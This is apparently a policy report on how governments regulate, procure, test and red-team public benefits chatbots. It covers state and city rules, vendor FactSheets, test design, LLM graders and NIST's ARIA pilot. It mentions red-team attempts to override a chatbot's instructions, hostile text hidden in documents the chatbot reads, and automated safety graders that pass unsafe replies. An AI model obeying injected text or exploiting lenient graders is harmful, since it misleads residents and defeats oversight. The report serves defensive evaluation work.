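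| Vermont | AI that makes or supports government decisions | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Inventory required | Silent |

The office's duties for the benefits chatbot would differ considerably between states. In Texas, the chatbot probably falls outside the "heightened scrutiny" category, because it neither makes a decision nor controls one. The office would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but could skip the assessment and the performance measures. The narrow reading of M-25-21 leads to much the same result, but the Texas wording is clearer.

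Connecticut's requirement applies far more broadly. An agency there may not implement any AI system until it has assessed whether the system will cause unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group. It covers the chatbot even if the chatbot only gives office hours. But a chatbot that gives every laid-off worker the same wrong filing advice could pass, because it harms all groups alike. The assessment would be much more likely to catch a chatbot that is accurate in English but unreliable in Spanish.

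Kentucky's disclosure duty covers AI that produces information for the public, so the chatbot needs a notice there too. The state also requires a central registry and a process for approving uses. The amount of testing would depend on what the approving officials ask to see. In Maryland, the main question is whether the chatbot counts as high-risk, and the office must consult the central technology department's policies for the details.

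Vermont's inventory must record whether each system has been independently tested for bias, has a known bias, or is untested. An agency can therefore comply by reporting that it ran no test. This disclosure doesn't protect people from bad answers, but it lets legislators and reporters ask why a particular system wasn't tested.

None of the five statutes requires red-teaming a chatbot or sets a maximum failure rate. Many states have even less in place. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that only a few states have mechanisms for deciding whether to use certain AI systems at all, and that too many leaders take the promised benefits at face value.

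### How states have carried out these duties

California's inventory of high-risk automated systems depends on departments reporting their systems accurately. In 2025, the state said publicly that it used none. A year later it reported six, including some it had failed to report before, according to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026). The inventory is separate from the risk form for generative AI, and the error does not show that departments skipped the form. But the form also relies on departments to describe their own systems correctly, and outsiders can't check it because it is confidential.

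Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's Executive Order 2023-19 created a governing board for generative AI and set principles such as accuracy, fairness and transparency. In January 2024, the state began a year-long pilot of ChatGPT in which 175 employees from 14 agencies eventually took part. They used it for tasks such as drafting, research and summarizing, and estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it.

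The pilot was a sensible way to begin because the group was small, the users were trained, and an employee could correct a draft before anyone outside the government saw it. This put the principle of human review into practice, which is hard to do with a public chatbot.

Time saved is a poor measure of accuracy, however. An employee who saves 95 minutes may still have missed errors, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many answers employees checked and how many were wrong. A state that wanted to turn such an assistant into a public chatbot would learn more from a log of every correction employees made. If 175 employees each checked ten answers a week, the state would have 1,750 checked answers weekly and could turn the most serious errors into test questions for the public version. It would still have to run a separate test with residents' questions, because residents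 and employees ask different things.

### Whether federal action can override these rules

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", that aims to limit state AI laws. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers onerous. It also asks White House advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules.

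The order tells the advisers not to propose pre-empting state laws on how state governments buy and use AI. A rule requiring California's benefits office to test its own chatbot clearly falls within that exception. But the exception applies only to the proposed legislation and does not expressly limit the task force or the Commerce Department's list.

Law firms have therefore advised some caution. California's March order requires state agencies, among other things, to publish a data minimization toolkit and issue guidance on watermarks. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* acknowledges that these requirements do not directly contradict federal guidance, but warns that someone may challenge them as "onerous" under the December order.

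A challenge to a simple testing rule would probably fail. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department would need to persuade a court that the rule conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation. In *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993), the Supreme Court let a state authority set labor terms for its own construction project because the authority was acting as a buyer, not a regulator. A state that refuses to buy a chatbot until it has tested the product is also acting as a buyer.

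Vendor certifications are easier to challenge in court. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The state was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to them. California's March order also asks for recommendations on keeping state bodies from contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If those recommendations led to a ban covering a vendor's conduct toward other customers, the vendor could argue that the ban resembles Wisconsin's law. The comparison is imperfect, since *Gould* rested on federal labor law and Congress has passed no similarly broad statute for AI. As late as September 2026, Newsom cited the lack of federal action as part of his justification for that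 month's California order.

Federal funding gives Washington a more practical way to influence state chatbots. Under the December order, the federal government is already trying to withhold some broadband funds from states with onerous AI laws. States must also follow federal rules to receive funding for food assistance and unemployment insurance. If the federal agencies that oversee those programs set conditions for chatbots, as far as their statutes allow, state benefits offices would have to meet them as well as state rules. Those conditions could just as easily require more testing as less.

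## What cities and counties require

Few cities have laws on testing chatbots. Most local rules are technology department policies, and they differ on whether anyone must examine a chatbot before residents can use it.

| City | Review before launch | Reviewer | Test results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| San José | Required, in depth for medium or high risk | Digital privacy officer and cybersecurity office | Yes, if the vendor's form contains any |
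| New York | Required by bills the council passed in 2025, for "algorithmic tools" | A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability | Only a list of the systems assessed |
| San Francisco | Early consultation, with no set review | Emerging technology team | Vendors' answers on accuracy and bias go into an inventory |
| Seattle | Approval of the purchase | Technology department | Not required |
| Boston | Not required by its 2023 guidelines | Nobody | Not required |

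### San José's review

San José has the most complete procedure of the five. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires staff to put AI systems through an "AI Review", and the city can dismiss an employee who breaks the policy.

Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), a department that wants a chatbot first goes to the digital privacy officer, who estimates the risk from the severity of the possible harm and whether people can opt out. Low-risk systems skip the full review. For the others, the department fills in an impact assessment and the vendor fills in an AI FactSheet. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then approve or reject the system, and some proposals also go to the city council. After approval, the city publishes both forms in an online inventory.

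The example of a hard case in San José's handbook is a chatbot built on ChatGPT that tells residents how to apply for social welfare programs, much like the benefits chatbot. The city says it could be medium- or high-risk depending on the context, and staff should choose the higher level when in doubt. San José therefore avoids the federal dispute over whether a chatbot's answer is a "principal basis" for a decision.

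The review's testing requirement is weaker. The department must answer the question "How can the City test the AI system before it is put into use?", but it can describe a possible test without running one, and the handbook sets no pass mark.

San José uses a Google system to translate residents' requests to its 311 helpline, which handles problems such as potholes and abandoned cars. The city's published review, the *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, gives the system's BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's translations match human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored 74 from English to Vietnamese but only 34 from Vietnamese to English. The city called the weaker result "still usable", approved the system and told staff to improve it.

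The city was unusually open in publishing those scores, which let residents see exactly what it accepted. But the low score affects the messages Vietnamese speakers send to the city, and BLEU does not measure how many of those messages staff would misunderstand. According to the form, Google also strongly discourages comparing BLEU scores across languages, so the gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. Some answers on the form appear to be the city's own guesses. For example, the entry on the system's best operating conditions contains a note that no documentation was available, followed by an inferred answer.

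In its impact assessment for the same tool, the City of San José wrote that it had also engaged vendors and city employees to check that the translations were correct. The city had removed an earlier translation tool after residents complained that some of its output was offensive.

### New York's reports and its new office

New York City first promised a framework for governing AI in its AI Action Plan of October 2023, then issued principles and staff guidance in 2024. It announced the plan together with its MyCity chatbot, so the chatbot reached the public before the framework existed. The chatbot was soon giving business owners advice that was illegal to follow.

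A separate law, Local Law 35, requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. A tool counts only if it analyzes data with AI or similar methods, helps make and carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025, up from 55 tools the year before.

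An agency could leave the benefits chatbot off this list by arguing that it only gives information and does not help anyone make decisions. A city official acknowledged to the council that not every application of AI meets the law's definition, according to testimony recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024).

The reports also come after launch, and they can omit the most useful number, which is the tool's accuracy. One entry covers a model that picks child-welfare investigations for extra review. The agency says it tested the model on 205,241 past observations but doesn't give its accuracy.

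In November 2025 the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) describes it as at least the city's third attempt to regulate AI in six years. The main bill, described in New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of algorithmic tools before agencies deploy them. The office can also take complaints from the public and order corrective action. The council voted 48 to 0, exceeding the 34 votes needed to override a mayor's veto.

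A second bill requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, according to New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office other AI initiatives* (2025). A third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed. The council and the mayor will get a summary of the results. Residents can learn from the list that the office assessed a chatbot, but not how many of its answers were wrong.

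If the office borrows the definition in Local Law 35, a chatbot that only gives information could also be exempt from assessment. In August 2026, the state comptroller found that the city had still only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

### Rules that limit what a chatbot may do

None of these cities bans public chatbots, but some have rules that are hard to apply to them. The city of San Diego requires a human to always be in the loop to check what AI is doing, according to Axios' *How San Diego is using AI* (2026). The city also runs a chatbot that interviews small-business owners about their cybersecurity and rates the threat they face. Read literally, the rule is as impractical for a live chatbot as California's human verification safeguard. If it only means that staff read transcripts later,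 they will find a mistake after the owner has seen it. San Diego County also promises human review of outputs on its *Artificial intelligence* page, along with risk reviews and a public inventory.

The *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) prohibit AI from making final decisions that affect individuals. When generative AI contributes substantially to public-facing work, the people affected must be told that city staff reviewed the content. A live chatbot can't truthfully display that notice, because staff don't review its replies before people see them.

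San José bans fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight, so a chatbot could explain a benefit but not deny one by itself. For public chatbots, the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) accept that no human will review the text and suggest a warning. The warning says the text may contain errors and ends, "Do not use it as an official source."

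### Guidance that only covers employees' drafts

Boston's interim guidelines of May 2023 encourage employees to experiment with generative AI and advise them to check its output, disclose its use and keep sensitive information out of their prompts. Seattle's policy of November 2023 is stricter. Employees must get tools through the city's approval process, and a person must review the output before official use.

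Most of San Francisco's guidelines are of this kind too. The advice is that staff should use AI for public-facing work only if they know the subject well enough to spot the AI's errors. That doesn't help a department decide whether a chatbot is ready for the public.

San Francisco's transparency ordinance, Chapter 22J, requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about each AI system in use, except those used solely for internal administration or cybersecurity. The answers cover accuracy, "preferably with numerical metrics", and the results of bias tests. But the guidelines tell departments to collect this information when they sign the contract "or shortly thereafter", so a department could buy a chatbot before learning that it is inaccurate.

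### The FactSheet, field by field

San José's FactSheet comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that the city helped start in November 2023. Vendors had been reluctant to tell San José about privacy and data use, and other cities had the same problem, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting, and the coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members. Any government can copy and edit its templates.

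The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* consists of open questions. These are the ones that bear on testing, with the follow-up that a benefits office might add:

| Field | What the vendor describes | What the benefits office should also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The data and conditions used in testing | Did the testers use residents' real questions? |
| Performance metrics | The measures used, the current scores, and how a buyer can monitor them | How many answers were harmful, out of how many? |
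| Update procedure | How often models change, and whether the buyer can keep the old one | Will we have time to repeat our tests first? |
| Poor conditions | The system's limits, its likely errors, and what makes them more likely | Which benefits questions does it get wrong most often? |
| Bias | Known biases and how the system handles them | What are the separate scores for English and Spanish? |
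| Independent study | Any study of accuracy, bias or disparate impact, and whether the agency may read it | Which version did the study cover? |
| Reporting problems | How the agency can flag poor performance | Who replies, and how soon? |

None of the fields covers red-teaming, so the office has to raise that itself.

A vendor that fills in the FactSheet describes its system but does not promise that it will perform as described. The coalition's standard vendor agreement is meant to supply that promise, with standards and requirements for AI systems that a purchasing office can put into its contract. The benefits office should attach the completed FactSheet to that contract and add a right to test the finished chatbot before launch and after every major update. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some government AI contracts last a decade or more, so an office that leaves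 out this right could go without it for years.

### What vendors write on the form

The best evidence on the FactSheet comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. In 21 of the forms, the vendor gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure but gave no number. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data.

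One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the benefits chatbot were that accurate, it would give 100,000 inaccurate answers a year. Some would be harmless and others would cost people money, but the buyer can't tell from the form how many of each to expect.

Vendors gave several reasons for writing so little. Some saw the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Others feared that competitors would learn their methods through public records requests. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know the answers. The coalition's checks don't solve this because they mostly cover whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate.

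The study covers only forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025, and a city that requires good answers before it buys may get more information. Kuehnert and colleagues still consider the form a useful way to start a conversation. They advise cities to follow it with audits, pilots or tests of their own.

### Buying a chatbot that nobody can test

That advice is hardest for small governments to follow. The coalition's starter guide suggests giving the FactSheet and vendor agreement to the purchasing team, the policy manual to the AI expert and the incident plan to the cybersecurity expert. In a town of 20,000 people, one person may fill all three roles. The FactSheet then easily becomes a substitute for technical staff. The purchasing officer gets back a completed form but has no means of judging the answers. One finance specialist from a small city told the researchers, "I don't care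 about the programming", and wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem.

A large county can do much more testing. Maricopa County, Arizona, which has more than four million residents, tested its chatbot Mari on 11,000 prompts before launching it in June 2026, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*. Few small towns could have tried a tenth as many. The total was nearly as large as the number of questions the public had asked Mari by the end of August, about 12,000. The number of test prompts doesn't show how good the answers were.

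Small governments may have more capacity to test AI than they think. A county's caseworkers know the income limits, so they can tell whether a chatbot has given the right one. The county needs engineers mainly to find out why an answer is wrong, and it can require the vendor to do that. The main shortages are caseworkers' time and staff whose job is to organize the test.

### Sharing the tests

Sharing test questions would save much of that time. Suppose ten counties in one state each want to test a benefits chatbot on 500 questions. Writing a question and its correct answer takes a caseworker 20 minutes, and marking a chatbot's reply takes three. Working separately, the ten counties would spend about 1,900 hours in total. If they wrote one set together and each marked its own chatbot's replies, they would spend about 420. Acting together would also give them more influence over a vendor,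 who can ignore one small county more easily than ten.

Some of this cooperation may already be starting. Franke (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Assist With Central Oregon Government Work* that local government staff in Central Oregon use chatbots for tasks such as summarizing emails and drafting press releases, and that their governments have begun a regional discussion about AI.

Sharing test scores instead of test questions is risky because a county that buys the same product as its neighbor but connects it to outdated pages could get far worse answers. Each county may also assume that another one checked carefully. If the shared questions leave out people who have just moved from another state, every county that uses them will miss the same fault. Vendors could also train their systems on widely circulated test questions.

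Counties can avoid most of these problems by sharing the questions and model answers but running the test on their own finished chatbots. Each should add perhaps 50 questions about its own offices and deadlines and not show them to the vendor. At the same rates, that would take a caseworker about 19 hours, which even a small county can probably spare.

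## How to test answers and red-team a public chatbot

The rules that require testing leave the method to the agency. For the benefits chatbot, a competent tester would collect questions people really ask, write down the correct answers, ask the finished system each question several times, and have caseworkers grade the replies. Other people would then try to make the chatbot misbehave. The work takes a lot of caseworkers' time.

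### What NIST recommends

The closest thing to federal instructions is NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It is voluntary and offers a long list of suggested actions instead of a procedure. NIST suggests comparing a system's output with known correct answers, testing under conditions similar to real use, and breaking down the scores by demographic group. It also suggests giving the results to whoever approves the release, which M-25-21 does not expressly require, and recording the risks that testers could not measure.

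NIST warned that current pre-launch tests "may be inadequate" or may not match the setting in which people will use the system. Passing a licensing exam written for humans does not show that a model can do the job, and trying to break its safeguards does not measure how often it answers correctly. An agency therefore needs to test the chatbot with ordinary questions as well as red-team it.

NIST's later guidance concentrates on benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to open a draft, AI 800-2, for comment. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at organizations that deploy or build AI, and acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

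AI 800-3, which NIST described in *New Report* in February, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a test's questions from its accuracy on the much larger set of questions they represent. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST showed how statistical modeling can estimate accuracy on the larger set and identify the hard questions. The benefits department needs to know how accurately its chatbot will answer the 1,000,000 questions residents will ask, so its 2,000 test questions are useful only to the extent that they resemble those.

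Recent guidance offers less help with red-teaming. A July 2026 guide to automated evaluations from an international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly excludes it, so testers have to go back to the 2024 profile.

### Collecting the questions

The best sources of test questions are the website's search queries and the call center's log. Search queries are especially useful because they preserve people's misspellings and omissions, whereas call center staff may tidy up a question as they write it down. Testers should remove names and case numbers but keep the misspellings. Neither source includes people who never got through, so the department should also ask a legal aid office or a food bank what its clients get stuck on.

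The benefits department might build four sets (the sizes are only illustrative):

| Set | Size | How staff choose the questions | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 2,000 | At random from recent searches and calls | An estimate of the failure rate |
| Costly questions | 200 | From every deadline, income limit and appeal rule | Whether the worst errors occur |
| Paired cases | 100 pairs | Two people who differ in one decisive fact | Whether the chatbot notices that fact |
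| Questions to decline or hand over | 100 | Requests outside the chatbot's job, each with a similar one it should answer | Whether it refuses too little or too much |

Staff should report the four scores separately, because only the first set is a random sample of what residents ask.

Paired cases are an easy way to catch a chatbot that guesses. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) asked about each of 50 American government benefits twice, once for a person who qualified and once for a person who did not. A model that tells everyone they qualify gets exactly half of the answers right.

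A language model can help write questions about pages that residents rarely ask about. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write multiple-choice questions about public information in the United States, Canada and Australia, based on 576 official pages. The model produced wrong options by changing a threshold, reversing a condition or altering a deadline, much like the mistakes chatbots make. Two people then checked all 4,354 questions against the pages and kept 94 percent.

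The best of the ten models tested, all of which could search the web, chose exactly the right options 78 percent of the time. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93 percent on a subset of 150 questions. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed. The average score also fell from 66 percent on federal questions to 57 percent on local ones, and this pattern will probably last longer. A county should therefore not assume that a model that answers well about federal benefits will do as well on questions about the county's bus passes.

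Questions written from official pages are seriously limited because they use the page's vocabulary and, in Liu and colleagues' method, each must be answerable from a single page. But a laid-off worker may ask about unemployment payments, food assistance and her daughter's asthma medicine in one question. Generated questions can fill gaps in the call log, but they shouldn't replace it.

### Writing the correct answers

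Caseworkers should draft the answers, because they know what claimants do next, and legal staff should check them. A paragraph of model prose is not much use to a marker, who has to compare it with a reply that may be right in entirely different words. A short list of requirements is easier to apply. For a worker who asks when to file for unemployment while she is still receiving severance pay, in a state that pays nothing for the weeks before a claim, the answer sheet might read:

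- **Must include:** file now, without waiting for the severance pay to end.
- **Should include:** a link to the claim form.
- **Must not include:** any suggestion to collect all her documents before filing.
- **Source:** the sentence on the official page that states the rule, copied word for word.
- **Check again:** when the legislature changes the rule, or in six months.

Copying the sentence that supports each expected answer prevents arguments later. It also reveals missing guidance when nobody can find a sentence that supports what every caseworker believes. If two experienced caseworkers give different answers, the department should settle the rule and correct its website before treating the chatbot's answer as an error.

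Preparing answer sheets for all 2,000 ordinary questions would take 667 hours at 20 minutes each. Many of the questions will be the same in substance. If only 300 are distinct, the work would take 100 hours.

### Asking more than once

Testing a chatbot only once on each question can overstate its reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when scoring required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants.

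Random errors alone could explain a fall of that size. If a model answers a question correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer it correctly four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time.

The benefits chatbot may not show the same drop. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text chatbot doesn't use. They also tested models without external tools. An agency's chatbot depends on retrieval, and a slightly different question may bring up a different page.

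A test that asks each question once can give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate if the questions are a random sample, but it cannot show which answers are unreliable. Suppose the chatbot gives a worker with severance pay the wrong advice 3 percent of the time. One try will miss the fault 97 times in 100, and even ten tries will miss it about 74 times in 100.

Running a question again takes almost no effort compared with marking the reply. The department could run all 2,000 ordinary questions five times and use software to find replies to the same question that differ in a date, an amount or a yes-or-no verdict. Caseworkers would mark one randomly chosen reply to each question to estimate the failure rate. They would also mark the other four replies wherever the software found a difference. If that happened for 80 questions, the extra marking would take 16 hours. Comparing replies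 will not reveal an error that appears in all five, but the caseworker who marks one of them can catch it.

Tests also need to vary the wording of questions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found that models' factual answers, including on benefits, changed with the way the asker wrote. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) tested a public-administration chatbot with both direct and verbose versions of the questions. For questions where a wrong answer would be costly, the benefits department could test the original query, a tidy version, a rambling one with irrelevant details, and a version in each language the chatbot offers. People who speak those languages should write the translations, since a machine translation will probably be more formal than what a claimant would type.

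Each run should start a new conversation and use the same model version, instructions and filters that residents will get. A smaller set of tests should consist of whole conversations, because later messages may change the correct answer to an earlier question, such as when a claimant mentions in her third message that she has moved from another state.

### Marking the replies

Correctness, completeness and harm need separate scores, because a single score out of five would not show which of these an answer failed on. An accurate but incomplete list of documents can cause harm by leading a worker to file two weeks late, while a reply that gets the agency's founding date wrong is incorrect but harmless.

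Before marking, staff should agree on a severity scale and on the results that would stop the launch. The pass marks here are invented, and apply to the 2,000 ordinary questions:

| Severity | Example | Most the department will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A stilted sentence, or a link to the wrong section of the right page | 60 |
| Harmful but recoverable | A missing document that delays a payment by a week | 3 |
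| Harmful and irreversible | Advice that makes a worker lose weeks of benefits | None |

One irreversible error in any of the four sets should stop the launch until the team has found and fixed the cause. Even if the tests find no such errors, rare ones may remain, because 2,000 questions are too few to rule them out.

Someone must also check the markers by having two caseworkers mark the same 200 replies without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose each calls eight replies harmful, but they agree on only four of those. They have then given the same verdict on 192 of the 200 replies, or 96 percent. That figure is misleading because nearly all the replies were harmless, which made most of the agreement inevitable.

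Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement two markers would reach by chance and divides by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two caseworkers agreed on 96 percent of replies, but two people who each mark 4 percent of replies as harmful would agree on 92.3 percent by chance. Their kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The caseworkers disagree about what counts as harm, and they should discuss the eight disputed replies and rewrite the marking instructions before going on.

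### Refusals and hand-off to a person

A benefits chatbot should decline some requests, such as predicting whether a claimant will win her appeal. It can fail by answering these requests or by refusing ones it should answer. A tester who checks only for wrong answers will reward a chatbot that refuses everything, so the fourth set pairs each question the chatbot should decline with a similar one it should answer. For example, the chatbot should decline to help a man find out where his ex-wife now collects her benefits, but it should answer a woman who asks whether leaving a violent husband changes who counts as part of her household for food assistance.

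Vague questions cause a less obvious kind of refusal. In the British pilots described in Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), some users got no answer because the chatbot could not confidently answer their questions as phrased. The team changed the chatbot to ask a clarifying question instead. Testers should therefore mark a good clarifying question as a success, then supply the missing fact and mark the resulting answer.

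Testing the hand-off from the chatbot to a human is simple but easy to forget. Staff should try every route the chatbot offers to a person, calling during the stated hours in both English and Spanish and timing the wait. They should also try at 11 p.m., and check what the chatbot tells someone who mentions suicide when the office is closed. If the chatbot says it will pass on the conversation, the tester should ask the person who answers what they received. The test fails if the chatbot refers people to a phone that nobody answers, even if the model responded as it should.

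### Using a language model as the marker

The five runs of the ordinary questions alone produce 10,000 replies, which would take caseworkers 500 hours to mark. Many testers now give this job to another language model, which researchers often call an "LLM judge". It receives the question, the reply and the marking instructions. It is fast and cheap, but its accuracy varies greatly with the kind of answer it marks.

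Grading by a model works best for short factual answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a grader model and two people compared 400 short answers with reference answers, and every pair of graders agreed with a kappa of at least 0.93. An agency could use a model in the same way to check a chatbot's answer about an income limit against the figure on the answer sheet.

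Advice is much harder to grade. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, a task close to an agency's. GPT-5.4 gave its answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human graders gave 1.24, and agreement between them was low (kappa 0.14). GPT-5.4 was given the passages the chatbot had retrieved, so it may have had little basis for catching errors when those were the wrong passages. *BLUEX v2* (2026), on Brazilian university entrance exams, also found that its automated grader erred mainly by passing answers that people had failed.

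High agreement with human reviewers can conceal this leniency. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a grader matched human verdicts on 93 percent of 200 replies, of which it had called 100 safe and 100 unsafe. The reviewers judged 112 unsafe. These figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged one reply and passed 13 unsafe ones, so about one in eight of the replies it called safe were unsafe.

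*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six grader models were less reliable when judging advice in regulated fields such as finance than when judging violence. Benefits advice is probably more like finance. One grader gave the same safety verdict in 98.7 percent of comparisons between translations of a reply because it called almost everything safe in every language. Its agreement was only 0.09 on a measure similar to kappa, which corrects for chance.

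Automated graders seem to overestimate how often red-team attacks succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better on average than a coin flip, and greatly overestimated how many attacks had worked. Strange prompts tend to produce replies unlike the ones developers use to validate their graders, so people should mark the red team's results.

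Adding more graders may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges: Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small graders from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large grader. It also cites evidence that models favor their own writing, which is a good reason not to let the chatbot's model grade its own answers.

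Human markers are also an imperfect standard. When four people labeled 168 images for *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), pairs of them gave the same label 58 percent of the time on average, and the automated grader agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with one another. If a department's grader disagrees with its caseworkers, the department should first check whether the caseworkers agree with one another.

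### Correcting the grader's total

If people mark a sample of replies that the grader has also marked, they can learn how often it catches a harmful reply and how often it raises a false alarm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct the overall score. Applied to harmful replies, the correction is:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

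Suppose 10 of the 10,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 90 percent of harmful replies but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag nine harmful replies and about 100 harmless ones, giving a raw rate of 1.09 percent, nearly 11 times the true rate. The formula corrects this to 0.1 percent. But when harm is this rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the false-alarm rate estimated from the human-marked sample were 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected rate would be about 0.2 percent, twice the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the grader's error rates, the size of the human-marked sample and the margin of error along with any corrected score.

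When harms are rare, the grader is more useful for selecting replies for people to review than for estimating how often harm occurs. Caseworkers could read all 109 flagged replies in about five and a half hours and discard the false alarms. They should also read a few hundred of the replies the grader passed. That sample would probably not include the one harmful reply the grader missed in this example, but it would expose a grader that misses many.

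### Planning the red team

A red team starts with a written scope, which should name the exact version under attack, the harms the team is looking for, the dates, and the official who authorized the exercise. The team should attack the whole chatbot, with its filters on, in a copy that contains invented claimants instead of real ones. If an attack fails only because the filter blocks a particular phrase, the team will want a second round with the filter off to see how the chatbot responds without it.

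NIST's profile describes red teams of ordinary members of the public, of experts, of both together, and of people working with AI. It also suggests that people who developed the system should not run the exercise. For the benefits chatbot, three groups would each find things the others miss:

| Who takes part | What they are likely to try |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers and appeals staff | Unusual but real cases in which a plausible answer would cost a claimant money |
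| Residents who have claimed benefits | Anger, confusion, half-remembered rules, slang, and several problems at once |
| Security staff | Requests for other people's data, attempts to override the agency's instructions, and hostile text hidden in documents the chatbot reads |

The department should pay the residents. Their work is skilled, and an unpaid panel will leave out many people who use the service but can't afford to volunteer. NIST advises agencies to follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and compensation.

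Red-teamers should test for the same kinds of harm that the department defined for ordinary questions. The week is better spent on harms specific to the agency's work than on trying to get weapons instructions out of the model, because the developer has probably tested for that already.

For each attempt, the team should record the time, the chatbot version, the complete conversation, what the tester was trying to get, and whether the attempt worked. It should record failed attempts too, because a list of successes doesn't show how much testing was done. When an attack works, the tester should repeat it at least ten times to find out whether it works reliably or was a fluke.

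Severity depends on the harm and on how easily it happens. An irreversible harm that a confused claimant could trigger by accident should stop the launch. If the same harm took a specialist three days to produce and affects only the specialist's own screen, the fix can wait. A leak of other people's data should stop the launch however long it took to produce, because the next attacker can copy the method in a minute.

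After a fix, the team should retry the original attack and several new versions of it, because a filter that blocks one wording may miss another. The department must then rerun the ordinary questions, since a stricter instruction against discussing other people's records could easily stop the chatbot from explaining how to add a newborn to a claim.

### NIST's pilot exercise

NIST has tried combining scripted questions, red-teaming and ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The tasks were deliberately harmless. Testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the plot of a television series (a stand-in for private information), suggest a meal that broke someone's dietary rules (a stand-in for failures of personalization), or confidently give false travel directions.

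The red-teamers also reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they took. Field testers simply used the chatbots to plan a meal or a trip. NIST (2025) published risk scores for three examples, where 10 is the worst possible. The columns cover different applications and tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense:

| Kind of test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
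|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

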